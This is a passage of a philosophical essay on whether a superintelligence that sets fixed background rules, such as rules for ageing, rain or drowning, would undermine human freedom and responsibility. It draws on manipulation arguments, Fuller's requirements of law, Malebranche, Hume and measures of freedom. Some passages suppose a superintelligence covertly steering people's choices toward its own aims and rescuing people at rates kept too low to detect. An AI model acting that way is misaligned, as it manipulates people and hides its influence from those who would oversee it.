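1. Ernie is neither free nor morally responsible for anything he does, because of how his zygote came about in a deterministic universe.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came about and the way any normal zygote does in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

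To support the second step, Mele imagines another universe in which the same zygote forms naturally and Ernie lives exactly the same life. Ernie doesn't control the laws of nature or what caused his zygote in either universe, so it is hard to see how he could be free in one and not the other. Mele doesn't endorse the conclusion, because he is undecided about the first step.

Todd, in *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, asks why Diana isn't nervous about how Ernie will use his free will if she really gave it to him. Her confidence suggests to Todd that Ernie can't do otherwise. A real rule-setter would have reason to be nervous. Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, argue that even determinism wouldn't make perfect prediction possible in a world with laws like ours. But people manipulate each other all the time without perfect predictions, so this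 does little to reassure anyone who worries about a superintelligence.

Derk Pereboom approaches the same conclusion more gradually, through four versions of a story in which a Professor Plum murders a Ms White for selfish reasons. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, summarises them:

- **Case 1.** Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning more selfish, and they know that he will therefore decide to kill White.
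- **Case 2.** Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they never interfere with him afterwards.
- **Case 3.** Strict training at home and in his community made Plum selfish in the same way.
- **Case 4.** Plum is an ordinary human being in a deterministic world.

In every case Plum meets the conditions that philosophers have proposed for acting freely in a deterministic world. He acts in character, he wants to be moved by the desires that move him, he responds to reasons, and he can understand moral reasons. Pereboom expects us to say that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1. He then claims that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that could make Plum responsible in one but not the other, so Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either.

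Plum's upbringing is the case closest to background rules, because nobody touches his brain and the influence works through the society around him. Murray and Lombrozo (2017) mention Robert Kane's version of the argument, which is closer still. It uses *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a planned community that conditions its citizens' behaviour. Kane calls this sort of power covert non-constraining control, where people do whatever they want but someone else has arranged what they will want.

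If Mele's argument or Pereboom's works, people in a world designed by a superintelligence aren't responsible for what they do. But people in an undesigned deterministic world aren't responsible either, so the design doesn't take away any responsibility they would otherwise have had. Mickelson reaches a similar result without appealing to determinism. On her account, Ernie isn't responsible because he didn't create himself, which is true of everyone. People who accept these arguments can't object that a superintelligence takes away people's freedom by setting the rules, though they may have other objections.

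### If Ernie is responsible after all

Compatibilists, who think that people can be free and responsible in a deterministic world, have to reject a step in these arguments. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) sorts compatibilist replies into two groups. Compatibilists who give hard-line replies say that the designed person is responsible, while those who give soft-line replies say that he differs from an ordinary person in some way that matters.

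Fischer, for example, takes the hard line in *The Zygote Argument remixed*. John and Mary use contraception, it fails, and they have a son, Ernie, who performs some act thirty years later. That his parents were trying not to have him obviously doesn't affect his responsibility for the act. Fischer then changes the story a little at a time. John and Mary might have wanted a baby, or had detailed hopes for him, or even conceived him at a precise moment because they believed this would lead him to perform that very act. Fischer can't see how any of this would matter thirty years later, and he thinks the same must go for Diana.

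He admits that someone who starts with Diana may lean the other way, and he calls the result a stalemate. Michael McKenna makes a similar argument about Professor Plum. He starts with the ordinary man in Case 4, says that a fair-minded person should be undecided about him, and concludes that we should also be undecided about the man the neuroscientists manipulate. Harry Frankfurt goes further. He thinks that how freely someone acts does not depend on the origin of the conditions that led him to act.

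On the hard line, people in a designed world are as responsible as anyone else. A man who murdered his brother for a farm couldn't excuse himself on the grounds that a superintelligence had chosen the law of inheritance. But it might be hypocritical for the superintelligence to blame him. De Marco and Cyr describe an example of Todd's in which God creates a deterministic universe knowing that Ernie will kill a man in it. Todd thinks it would be very odd for God to blame Ernie, and that this is evidence Ernie isn't to blame. Some of his critics reply that God was involved in the murder and so has lost the right to complain about it, whatever Ernie deserves. A superintelligence that had foreseen the murder when it chose the law would be in much the same position.

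The hard line also doesn't answer the sceptic's complaint about the $250. She said that you would have ended up with $999,750 anyway. She never denied that you worked for it or that you deserve credit for it. According to De Marco and Cyr, Fischer has since argued that manipulated people trouble us because they lack autonomy, and that people can be responsible without autonomy. If he is right, a rule-setter could leave everyone fully responsible for their actions but with little control over how their lives turned out.

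### If a designer makes a difference

Buckareff takes a soft line, but only on Case 1, in which the neuroscientists press a button. The argument starts from a thought experiment by Christopher Peacocke, in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions from his brain and decides to produce exactly the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The man's arm moves as he intended, but only because someone else decided it should. Most philosophers who discuss such cases think he hasn't acted at all. Buckareff argues that Plum doesn't act in Case 1 either, because the process that leads to his decision runs through another agent's will. On this view, ordinary determinism doesn't have the same effect, because ordinary causes don't have wills.

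If this is right, it supports part of what Yudkowsky hoped for. A superintelligence that adjusted people's brains whenever they were about to choose badly would stop them from acting at all, while one that set the rules for ageing and then left them alone would not. Some compatibilists who take the hard line on Ernie also accept this kind of difference. Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* describes Fischer's reply to the manipulation argument as soft-line, at least at first.

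Other philosophers think that even a designer who does all her work in advance takes something away. De Marco and Cyr (2024) discuss several versions of this idea in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, including one from Gideon Yaffe. He compares a prisoner whom someone is training to be docile with one who becomes docile through bad luck. If the unlucky prisoner started to become rebellious, nothing would stop him, but the trainer would put the other prisoner back on course, so the trained prisoner has fewer lives open to him. By this standard, a superintelligence that changed the rules every time people strayed from its plan would be much worse than one that set them once. But a planner with enough foresight can make all her corrections before she starts, and De Marco and Cyr argue that Ernie would seem no freer if Diana dropped dead as soon as she had made the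 zygote.

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias define the source of an action as the earlier factor that best predicts it across a range of changed circumstances. Suppose Ernie is about to act when his sister texts him that she has landed on Mars, and he is so proud of her that he forgets what he was doing. His decision would then have failed to produce the act. Diana's decision would still have produced it, because she would have foreseen the text and built a different zygote. They conclude that the source of Ernie's action is Diana's decision, not his own.

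Background rules do better on this test, at least for individuals. If a superintelligence makes ageing optional and a woman of fifty trains as a surgeon, the best predictor of her training is her own decision to do it. Had she decided to keep bees instead, she would have done so under the same rule. But the rule may predict how many fifty-year-olds retrain much better than any one person's decision does. As with the grant, individuals control what they do themselves, but the rule-setter may have more control over the total than they do.

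De Marco and Cyr doubt that a designer's plans are what matters. In an example they adapt from Mele, psychologists erase the values of a kind woman called Sally while she sleeps and replace them with a murderer's, so that she will kill her neighbour George. She does, and then she kills another neighbour, Henry, because he saw her getting rid of the body. The psychologists neither intended nor foresaw Henry's death, but Sally seems no more responsible for it than for George's. In another example, a freak electromagnetic storm does to a woman called Natalie what the psychologists did to Sally. Many people would excuse Natalie too, though nobody planned anything.

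These examples suggest that a superintelligence couldn't protect people's responsibility just by not aiming at particular actions. But Sally and Natalie lose their existing values overnight, with no chance to object. Someone who grows up under a new inheritance law has no earlier values for it to replace. She is more like Ernie, and people disagree about whether he is responsible for what he does.

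Kearns thinks manipulation arguments face a dilemma. If the goddess Diana's planning is what makes Ernie unfree, then he isn't like an ordinary person in a deterministic world, and we can't conclude anything about determinism from his case. If her planning makes no difference, then the argument doesn't need her. Kearns uses this dilemma to defend compatibilism, but it also matters for background rules. People under a superintelligence's rules would lose some freedom they would have had if the same rules had come about by accident only if Diana's planning does make a difference.

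### Using people's good judgment

All these philosophers ask whether a designer damages people's ability to guide themselves. Parmer (2023) points out in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* that a designer may prefer to leave that ability intact and use it.

Parmer thinks nudges work through rules of thumb, such as taking the first option that is good enough. Nobody has time to compare every snack in a shop, and someone who can drop a rule of thumb when she sees a reason to may be reasoning perfectly well, though critics often assume she is reasoning badly. For example, if an employee suspects that the "Wellness Guru" who laid out the company cafeteria really cares about profits, she can ignore his layout and look at everything.

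A grocer puts his most profitable snacks by the entrance and better, less profitable ones at about the same price by the tills. Many customers take the first snack that seems good enough. By Parmer's standards they have reasoned well, and nobody has interfered with their ability to do so. Yet the grocer has got them to buy what suits him when they had better reason to buy something else. His scheme works best on customers who are entirely happy with how they choose, because they have no wish to reconsider. Parmer concludes that the grocer uses one part of their autonomy, their ability to guide themselves, to undermine other parts of it.

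A background rule isn't a nudge in Parmer's sense. Parmer says a tax isn't one either, because people count it among their reasons for and against buying something. But whoever sets a tax or a law of nature relies on people's good judgment even more than the grocer does. Suppose a superintelligence wants a smaller human population, and changes human development so that children need thirty years of care instead of twenty. Many couples think hard about it and have one child instead of two. They haven't been mistaken or lazy, and the better they reason, the more reliably the superintelligence gets what it wants.

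The grocer's customers could have walked on to the tills and found a better snack. The couples can't find a better option because the rule has removed it, so they can only object to the options it left them and the purpose it serves. If people would have agreed, after long thought, that they wanted a smaller population, the superintelligence has helped them get it, though perhaps in a way they would have hated. If it wanted the land for its own projects, the couples are working for it without knowing. They would make the same careful decision in either case, and in Yudkowsky's version of the future nobody would tell them which it was. Finding out wouldn't help them in the way it helps the cafeteria employee, who can ignore the layout once she suspects the man who designed it, because their child would still need thirty years of care.

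## What do fixed general rules give people, and what harms do they let through?

If every child needs thirty years of care, couples can at least work out how long they will have to support a child and whether they can afford a second. They couldn't do this if a superintelligence decided separately how long each child would stay dependent. So a fixed rule may be worth having even though it steers people and can't be called neutral.

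*Free to Optimize* opens with a legal version of this idea, the principle of *stare decisis*, under which judges follow earlier decisions in similar cases. The usual justification is that people sign contracts and make other choices partly by predicting how a court would rule, and they can't predict much if every judge starts afresh. Yudkowsky had thought the principle was just respect for the past until he came across this justification, which doesn't assume that earlier judges were wiser. On this view, the law is meant to make people's surroundings predictable enough for them to improve their own lives, rather than to make the world perfect.

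Readers of the essay pointed out harms that fixed general rules let through. One described a good person who drives carelessly and hits someone loathsome who was doing nothing wrong. The rule makes the good person pay. A judge whose decision will bind later courts has a reason to accept that, because she has to think about careless drivers in general. Another reader said the legal system's designers chose to be consistent and repeat mistakes rather than correct them and be inconsistent. This reader thought it absurd to call the result a justice system. A third would still prefer fixed unemployment benefits to having an official decide whether the money would make a particular person lazy.

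The case for binding a superintelligence to precedent rests on what people can predict, and they would find a superintelligence harder to predict than a judge, even though it would make fewer mistakes than a court. The commenter who said that people can predict judges by thinking similar thoughts added that this works less well for gods who are smarter than humans. If a superintelligence decided every case on its merits, its decisions might all be excellent and still look arbitrary to the people who had to plan around them.

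Hayek contrasts formal rules with orders and compares the rules to signposts, which are useful to drivers with different destinations. He also argues that the more a state plans, the harder it becomes for individuals to plan, because the state's decisions depend on the circumstances of the moment. Suppose a superintelligence controls the rain and sends it each week wherever crops need it most. A farmer choosing between olives and rice can't tell how much rain she will get, because that depends on what everyone else plants. She might even do best to plant the thirstiest crop and rely on the superintelligence to water it. If rain instead fell every Tuesday, in an amount that depended only on latitude, some would fall where nobody needed it, but she would know what to plant.

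Hayek says it may matter more that a rule has no exceptions than that it has the right content. His example is driving on the left or the right, where either works if everyone does the same. This holds for rules that mainly coordinate people, but much less for rules about ageing, where one rule without exceptions might let people live for eight hundred years and another might kill them at thirty.

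### Fuller's eight requirements

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller explains what people need from rules through the story of a king called Rex, who tries to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. Rex begins by deciding each dispute as it comes, and nobody can find a pattern in his decisions. He writes a code but keeps it secret. Then he decides cases by rules that he reveals only afterwards. When he publishes a code, nobody can understand it, and a clearer version contradicts itself. The next version requires things that nobody can do. Rex then amends the code so often that people can't keep up, and once he stops changing it, his judgments bear no relation to it.

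Each failure corresponds to something that Fuller requires of law. The table applies his requirements to rules about ageing.

| Requirement | A rule that meets it | A rule that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| General | All bodies repair themselves at the same speed | The superintelligence picks a speed for each person every birthday |
| Public | Anyone can look up the speed | The speed depends on something nobody knows about |
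| Not retroactive | A new speed affects only the years people have yet to live | People wake up decades older because of what they ate as children |
| Clear | Bodies stop declining at twenty-five | Bodies decline at a suitable rate |
| Consistent | All announcements about ageing agree | One announcement promises an end to frailty, and another says that hearts will still wear out at ninety |
| Possible to follow | People stay healthy if they sleep eight hours a night | People stay healthy if they never sleep |
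| Stable | The speed stays the same for centuries | The speed changes every month |
| Applied as announced | Bodies do what the announcement said | Some people go on declining after twenty-five |

Gravity meets nearly all of Fuller's requirements without anyone's help. For most of history it wasn't public in his sense, because nobody could state it accurately, but children learn that cups fall by dropping a few. People learn less easily from experience when effects are slow. They worked with asbestos for decades before anyone connected it with cancer, because the cancers it causes appear so long after exposure. A superintelligence that wanted people to plan around a new rule for ageing would have to publish it, because people would be old before they could learn it from experience.

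Other requirements change their meaning when the rule works like a law of nature. Laws of nature can't contradict each other as statutes can, because something definite always happens, so only announcements of those laws can conflict. Nobody can disobey a law of nature, so in one sense it never demands the impossible. But Fuller worried that Rex would punish people for what they couldn't help, and ageing similarly harms everyone, though nobody can help growing old.

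The requirement that officials act as the rules say may matter most for a superintelligence. Gravity works without officials, but if a rule against frailty needs constant upkeep, the superintelligence is the official, and people depend on it to do what it announced. Fuller saw law as a kind of bargain in which citizens keep the rules and the government assures them that it will apply those rules. A rule about ageing works whether or not people cooperate, so a superintelligence would lose little by breaking its side of the bargain. It could keep the rule stable for centuries, but people would have only its word that it wouldn't change the rule at any time.

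### A reliable rule can be a terrible one

A rule that everyone with red hair dies on their fortieth birthday could meet all of Fuller's requirements and still be monstrous. It would be clear, consistent, perfectly reliable and easy to learn.

In his 1977 article *The Rule of Law and Its Virtue*, Joseph Raz argued that a legal system with racial segregation and religious persecution could, in principle, conform to the rule of law better than any Western democracy. He compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which makes the knife more useful whether a cook or a murderer is holding it.

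Fuller believed that wicked governments tend to break his requirements. After Hitler had his rivals killed in the summer of 1934, for example, his government passed a law that made the killings legal after the fact. This may be partly because such governments depend on soldiers, clerks and neighbours, who might refuse to help if they knew everything in advance. A superintelligence wouldn't need anyone's help to enforce a law of nature, so it could be wicked openly. Its victims would also have no way to disobey. Black passengers in the segregated American South could refuse to give up their seats on a bus, but a red-haired woman couldn't disobey a law of nature that made her die at forty.

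Raz thought the rule of law had some value, because respecting people's dignity includes treating them as able to plan their own future. If a rule fixed the age at which red-haired people die, those who knew it could have their children early, which would be harder if they died at random ages. But he described the rule of law as mainly a negative virtue, because it protects people from arbitrary power, a danger that the law itself creates. Fixed rules would similarly protect people from the whims of a superintelligence, though nobody would need that protection if there were no superintelligence. Showing that people are better off under its rules requires looking at what the rules do.

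### Could "nobody dies by accident" be a simple rule?

The rules that people want most may be hard to write. One reader of *Free to Optimize* thought that a superintelligence should "just plug the most important holes", starting with accidental death, and leave people to have fun. The commenter who doubted that improved rules could be as simple as gravity would presumably have replied that physics has no term for an accident. "Nobody dies by accident" is a good test because it is short and anyone can understand it.

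If a climber slips from a cliff, whatever enforces the rule against accidental death must distinguish her slip from a suicide or a push. Unlike gravity, it must therefore respond to what she and the people around her intended. It must also decide whether her death would count as an accident if she had climbed without a rope, knowing that one such climb in a hundred is fatal. If she survives the fall but dies of an infection three weeks later, it must decide whether the fall killed her. To save her, it could tighten her grip, soften the ground or stop her in mid-air, and each of these would lead people to climb differently.

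The commenter seems right, then, that the rule would need an intelligence to apply it. Yudkowsky replied that people need to understand only the rules, and that anything that understands humans can make comprehensibility one of its aims. This is a good reply for ordinary cases. Once people trusted the rule, they would rely on it as engineers rely on gravity. Someone in a hurry might leave her office by the window, knowing the fall wouldn't kill her because she didn't mean to die. Car makers might leave out airbags. Murder trials would be shorter, because a body with a stab wound would prove that somebody had meant to kill. None of these people would need to know how the superintelligence read anyone's intentions.

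The reply is weaker for unusual cases. A drunk driver doesn't mean to kill anyone but doesn't take much care to avoid it either, and courts have argued about recklessness for centuries. People could learn how the superintelligence treated such drivers only by watching its decisions, and these would help them only if it followed precedent, as a judge does, and decided similar cases the same way.

Readers of the essay had the same difficulty with tax. One claimed that the best tax code would take about a page. Another answered that somebody has to define income first, and that a single popular American tax credit already takes several pages. A commenter also argued that a law can be unambiguous or easy for ordinary people to understand, but not both. A superintelligence could keep its rules short by leaving the hard cases to its own judgment. Hayek objected to human laws that do this. He thought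 that a statute that refers to what is "fair" or "reasonable" leaves the decision to whoever applies it, and that if a law lets a board do as it pleases, the board's actions are legal but nobody can foresee them. In the extreme case, the whole law could be "the superintelligence will do whatever is best", which is short and general but almost useless for making plans.

A superintelligence could also avoid reading minds by setting less ambitious rules, such as giving everyone lungs that hold an hour's supply of oxygen and bones that break only under enormous force. These rules would work like ordinary physics, and engineers could specify them numerically. They would prevent most drownings and many deadly falls, along with some suicides and murders that the other rule would have allowed. But a child trapped under ice for two hours would still die. The commenter's objection therefore leaves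 room for improved rules, though it suggests that the simplest ones will only roughly match what people care about.

### Rain on the sea

A superintelligence that could have saved the child under the ice would have let her die because the rule about lungs made no exception for her. Christians have long had to explain why God would allow similar deaths. Nicolas Malebranche, a French priest and philosopher, gave one of the most thorough explanations in *A Treatise of Nature and Grace*, which he published in 1680 over the objections of the theologian Antoine Arnauld, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicolas Malebranche*.

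Malebranche asks why rain falls on the sea, where it does little good, while fields go dry. He admits that God could have arranged the rain better. To explain why God didn't, he distinguishes two ways God acts. Nadler (2021) explains in *Order, Laws and Divine Volitions* that a general volition is an act of will that accords with some law, while a particular volition accords with none. Pessin (2001), in *Malebranche's Distinction Between General and Particular Volitions*, adds that God acts by particular volitions only in miracles and in first creating the world. Likewise, a superintelligence that maintained a background rule would act by general volitions, and one that intervened case by case would act by particular ones.

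Malebranche thought that two laws governed the whole material world. Moving bodies tend to keep going in a straight line, and bodies that collide share out their motion according to their size. God foresaw everything that would follow from these laws, including storms that ruin the harvest and babies born with deformities that make them wretched. But Malebranche insists that God chose the laws because two such simple laws produce so much good, not for the sake of these results. To prevent each harm, God would have had to add more acts of will.

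Malebranche says that if God had specifically willed a field to be dry, it would be disobedient for a farmer to dig a channel and water it. Since the drought is only a by-product of general laws, the farmer may dig. The same reasoning applies to a superintelligence. If its rules let some children drown, it doesn't follow that it wants any child to drown, and a passer-by who dives in to save one isn't working against it. But if it decided case by case which children to save, a drowning child would be one it had decided not to save, and the passer-by might wonder whether a rescue would interfere with its plan.

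Malebranche and Arnauld disagreed about salvation. *Malebranche's Theodicy* (Rutherford, 2000) describes Arnauld's view as being that God chooses the people he will save by particular volitions, and so individually passes over everyone else. In Malebranche's view, God wants to save everyone and distributes grace by general laws, so some of it falls, like rain, on people who can't use it. This clears God of favouritism, but some people still go unsaved.

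Other parts of the theory make sense only for God. Malebranche thinks God acts for his own glory and that only simple, general laws are worthy of him. Rutherford points out that Malebranche, unlike Leibniz, therefore accepts that God could have made a world in which creatures were better off. A superintelligence that let children drown to keep its laws elegant would not be benevolent. If it cares about people, simplicity matters to it mainly because people have to learn the rules. Malebranche also thinks only a limited mind has to deal with circumstances as they arise, because an unlimited one can account for them all in advance. If so, a superintelligence has less excuse than a human legislature when one of its rules works badly.

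According to Rutherford, Malebranche accepts that it would be unjust for God to let innocent people suffer for the sake of general laws, and avoids concluding that God is unjust only by holding that nobody is truly innocent, because everyone shares in Adam's sin. Anyone who rejects that doctrine but keeps the rest of his theory would have to say that a superintelligence acts unjustly when it lets a child drown to keep its rules general.

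His treatment of miracles makes it too easy for a rule-setter to count as acting by general rules. He says that angels have power over the world under general laws that people don't know, so an event that breaks every known law may still follow a hidden one. Nadler notes that, on this view, many of the miracles in the Hebrew Bible are not true miracles. For any list of interventions, someone could write a general rule that requires exactly those. But a general rule is useful to people only if they can learn it, because they can't plan around a rule they don't know.

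### Do people need a world that can kill them?

Some modern philosophers who defend belief in God appeal less to God's dignity than to what people need. Richard Swinburne argued in *The Existence of God* (1979) that people can't choose responsibly unless they know what their actions will do, and that they normally learn this from past events. People who want to poison an enemy, or to keep poison away from their children, have to know that it kills, and they know this because it has already killed somebody. If God made every dose harmless, nobody could decide to poison anyone or take care not to. Swinburne concluded that people can have serious choices only if some harm happens.

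Swinburne argues that God doesn't simply tell people what is poisonous because, if he did this all the time, his existence would be so obvious that people would feel little temptation to do wrong. A superintelligence has no such reason to keep quiet about its rules, and Yudkowsky wanted people to know them. When it arrives, everybody will also already know that water drowns children, so another drowning would teach people almost nothing.

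Swinburne's demand for regularity transfers more easily to a superintelligence's rules. If some people who fell into a lake drowned and others didn't, for reasons nobody could discover, a father couldn't judge how close to the edge to let his daughter play. But a lake where nobody ever drowned would be just as regular as one where everyone who fell in and couldn't swim drowned.

Peter van Inwagen applies a similar argument to the world as a whole. He calls a world massively irregular if its laws fail in some massive way. In a 1991 article, he suggested that God could have spared animals hundreds of millions of years of suffering only by making such a world, and that the irregularity might have been at least as great a defect as the suffering. He offers this as a defence, meaning a story that is true for all anyone knows, which is enough to block an argument that God doesn't exist. A superintelligence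 deciding whether to reach under the ice needs better evidence, because it has to estimate whether saving the child, or every child like her, would make the world harder to understand.

Saving one child obviously wouldn't. Van Inwagen answers that there may be no smallest amount of suffering that would serve God's purposes. Allowing one disaster fewer would always have served them about as well, so God has to draw an arbitrary line somewhere. Similarly, a prison sentence of ten years less a day deters people about as well as one of ten years, but if a judge kept taking off a day for that reason, nobody would go to prison.

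Like van Inwagen's God, a superintelligence that valued predictability would have no exact number of rescues at which to stop. That doesn't justify rescuing no one, and the superintelligence, unlike that God, could tell people where it had drawn the line.

### Hume's unnoticed interventions

David Hume had answered much of this two centuries earlier in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779). In part XI, the sceptic Philo agrees that if God brought about every event by a separate act of will, people could no longer use their reason to run their lives. But he adds that nature already looks irregular to us. Storms and illnesses come from causes we can't see, and a being who knew those causes could adjust them without anyone noticing. A fleet on a good errand could always meet a fair wind. A small change to Caligula's brain in infancy might have made him a good emperor. A slightly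 higher wave could have drowned Julius Caesar and perhaps restored freedom to much of the world.

A superintelligence could secretly prevent some deaths without being detected. Suppose an average of 400 people drown in a country each year, and the deaths are independent of one another. The yearly total will then typically vary by about 20, the square root of 400. If a superintelligence saved all 400, people would notice within two weeks, but if it saved only ten a year, nobody could detect it from one year's figures. At ten a year, it would save 160 people over sixteen years, while chance would typically move the sixteen-year total by only 80 (the square root of 6,400). A statistician who knew the old average might then notice a drop, though she would probably attribute it to something else, such as swimming lessons. If the superintelligence had started before anyone kept records, she would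 have no old average for comparison.

A rule-setter can't defend every preventable death by saying that people need regular laws, because it could prevent a fair number without making the world less predictable. For a superintelligence, though, secret rescues have drawbacks that Philo had no reason to discuss. They are the kind of hidden help that Yudkowsky rejected. They would also make parents think the water was safer than it was, which would matter if the rescues stopped. And the superintelligence would have to pick ten people out of 400, which is the kind of favouritism that general rules are supposed to prevent. Many Romans would have disagreed with Philo's assumption that Caesar was the right man to drown.

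Philo allows that God may have good reasons, unknown to us, for not raising the wave. He thinks this can satisfy people who are already convinced of God's goodness, but not people who have to infer it from the state of the world. Most people living under a superintelligence would have to judge its goodness from what it did. If it let their child drown, they would have little reason to trust that it knew best.

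Philo's next complaint suggests a better remedy than secret rescues. Even under general laws, he says, harm would be rare if animals had some strength and skill in reserve for accidents. They have barely enough to survive, whereas a kind parent would have given them more. He also complains that useful things like wind and rain often become destructive in excess. A rule-setter could fix all of this by improving the general rules, without making exceptions. Lungs that hold an hour's oxygen are the kind of reserve Philo has in mind. Malebranche's God would have had to do without them if they required more complicated laws. A superintelligence would have to ask whether people could still learn the rules, which they probably could, since a rule about lungs isn't hard to learn.

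For children who would drown even with those lungs, a superintelligence could announce an exception in advance. Human laws often include such exceptions. In many countries ambulances may drive through red lights, and traffic lights are no less useful because other drivers know about this. A superintelligence could announce that it will lift any child under ten out of the water after fifty minutes. Parents could rely on this, though a few would probably rely on it too much.

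People could easily learn one exception like this, but not ten thousand. If the superintelligence added another whenever it foresaw a preventable death, it would end up managing lives case by case. If it stops before then, some child will die whom one more exception would have saved, perhaps an eleven-year-old. The superintelligence could tell her parents that the rules had to be short enough for people to learn, but they could reply that raising the age limit from ten to twelve wouldn't have made the rules any longer.

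## Can the rules be chosen simply to leave people as free as possible?

Wherever a superintelligence set the age limit for rescues, it would be deciding which outcomes mattered more. It could try to avoid such decisions by ignoring outcomes and choosing whichever rules leave people the most freedom. It then wouldn't have to judge whether a long life is better than a short one, because people would decide that for themselves.

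People would clearly be freer if the new rules let them do everything they could do under the old ones and something more. Few changes are that simple. If ageing became optional, people would gain a choice they never had, but young people would lose the chance to fill many of the positions that older people now leave. To say whether people were freer overall, the superintelligence would need a measure of freedom.

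### Counting options

Economists who work on this problem usually describe a person's situation as a set of options, of which she can choose one. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank such sets. Write *A* ≽ *B* if set *A* offers at least as much freedom as set *B*, *A* ≻ *B* if it offers more, and *A* ~ *B* if they offer the same. Pattanaik and Xu started from three axioms:

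1. The no-choice axiom: all sets with only one option offer the same freedom, so {*x*} ~ {*y*}.
2. The some-choice axiom: two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone, so {*x*, *y*} ≻ {*x*}.
3. The independence axiom: adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare. If *z* is in neither set, then *A* ≽ *B* exactly when *A* ∪ {*z*} ≽ *B* ∪ {*z*}.

They proved that only one consistent ranking satisfies all three. It ranks sets by how many options they contain, so that *A* ≽ *B* exactly when |*A*| ≥ |*B*|.

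Suppose one set of rules lets everyone choose a lifespan of 80 years (*a*), 80 years and a day (*b*), or 80 years and two days (*c*). Another lets them choose between 80 years (*a*) and 800 years (*d*). Most people would say that the choice between 80 and 800 leaves them far freer. The axioms lead to the opposite answer:

- {*b*} ~ {*d*}, because neither set offers a choice.
- {*a*, *b*} ~ {*a*, *d*}, by adding *a* to both.
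- {*b*, *c*} ≻ {*b*}, because two options beat one.
- {*a*, *b*, *c*} ≻ {*a*, *b*}, again by adding *a* to both.
- So {*a*, *b*, *c*} ≻ {*a*, *d*}.

*Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) gives the general proof, which works in much the same way. Swapping options one at a time shows that sets of equal size offer equal freedom, and adding any option to one of them then makes it offer more.

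Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle". In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) concludes that the trouble comes from the no-choice axiom, because it treats all options as interchangeable. If we instead weaken the some-choice axiom, so that a second option may leave freedom unchanged, only one other ranking becomes possible, which treats every set as equally free. If we also weaken independence, so that adding an option can turn a difference into a tie, we get rankings that count options up to some limit and ignore the rest. None of these rankings puts the choice between 80 and 800 years ahead.

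### Counting what people value

Amartya Sen rejected the no-choice axiom. In an example that Barberà and colleagues quote, he wants to take a short walk home from the office. He compares being allowed only to hop home on one leg with being allowed only to walk. He has one option in each case, but he thinks it would be absurd to say that he is equally free in both.

The simplest way to take value into account is to judge a set of options by the best one in it. Foster's example is Jill, a graduate who most wants to be a civil engineer. By this measure, she is as free when civil engineering is the only job open to her as when she can choose any job. A superintelligence that used this measure would have to work out what each person wants most and make sure they could get it, so it would be choosing outcomes again.

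Sen doesn't go that far. He asks what kinds of life people are really able to lead and, as Foster explains, counts those that they value "and have reason to value". This counts the other good careers open to Jill toward her freedom, but someone has to decide which careers people have reason to value.

Measuring freedom by what people want has another drawback. Isaiah Berlin noticed that a person could then become freer just by ceasing to want what she can't have. By this measure, a superintelligence whose rules shaped people over generations could make everyone perfectly free if children grew up wanting only what the rules allowed.

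To avoid relying on what one person happens to want, Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed that an extra option increases someone's freedom if some reasonable person in her position would prefer it to everything else in the set, and otherwise makes no difference. They showed that this conflicts with the no-choice axiom. Suppose every reasonable person would rather walk home than hop. Under their proposal, someone who may only hop becomes freer when she may also walk, but someone who may only walk becomes no freer when she may also hop. The axiom implies that hopping alone and walking alone offer equal freedom, so having both options would have to offer more freedom than walking alone and also the same amount.

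Giving up the no-choice axiom solves the logical problem, but we still have to decide who is reasonable, which Jones and Sugden took as given. If no reasonable person would choose to grow old, a superintelligence could abolish ageing without making anybody less free by this measure, though a woman who wanted to go on ageing would presumably disagree. Foster shows how much depends on whose preferences we count. If we count only one person's, we are back to judging each set of options by the best one in it. If we count every possible preference and require them all to agree, we can compare two sets only when one contains the other, so the superintelligence could not tell whether most changes to the rules would leave people more or less free.

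### Freedom as a physical quantity

The philosopher Ian Carter, in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), wanted to measure freedom without making judgements about value. He argues that freedom is valuable apart from the value of the particular things people are free to do, so it makes sense to ask how much of it someone has, as we can ask how much money she has. He describes actions physically, by where and when they take place, and considers which combinations of them a person could perform. This gives a sensible answer about lifespans, because someone with 720 more years to live could do far more than someone with two more days.

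Physical measures can give strange results elsewhere. Charles Taylor pointed out in 1979 that communist Albania had banned religion but probably had fewer traffic lights per head than Britain. Drivers in London had to stop at lights many times a day, whereas most believers would have gone to worship once a week at most. If we count the acts each country prevented, Albania might count as freer. A defender of Carter could reply that a government can't suppress religion without also restricting meetings, printing and travel, so a full count would favour Britain.

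That reply depends on how human governments enforce their rules. If a superintelligence changed human hearing so that nobody could perceive melody, people could still make every movement a violinist makes. A measure of physical actions would show little or no loss of freedom, though people would have lost music. Anyone who uses such a measure has judged that how much people can physically do matters more than what their actions mean to them.

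Carter's case for valuing freedom as such also depends partly on people not knowing which options will turn out to be worth having, which gives them reason to want plenty of options. Hayek wrote in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that there would be little case for liberty if anybody were omniscient. A superintelligence wouldn't know everything, but the better it could predict which options people would come to value, the less reason it would have to treat all options alike.

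### Which options are different?

Counting would give a better answer about lifespans if near-duplicates counted only once. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) applies the counting approach to the rules that turn people's choices into results. It repeats an example from Pattanaik and Xu in which someone who can already travel by blue car gets a red car as well. By simple counting she is now freer, but the paper counts only outcomes that differ in a way relevant to her.

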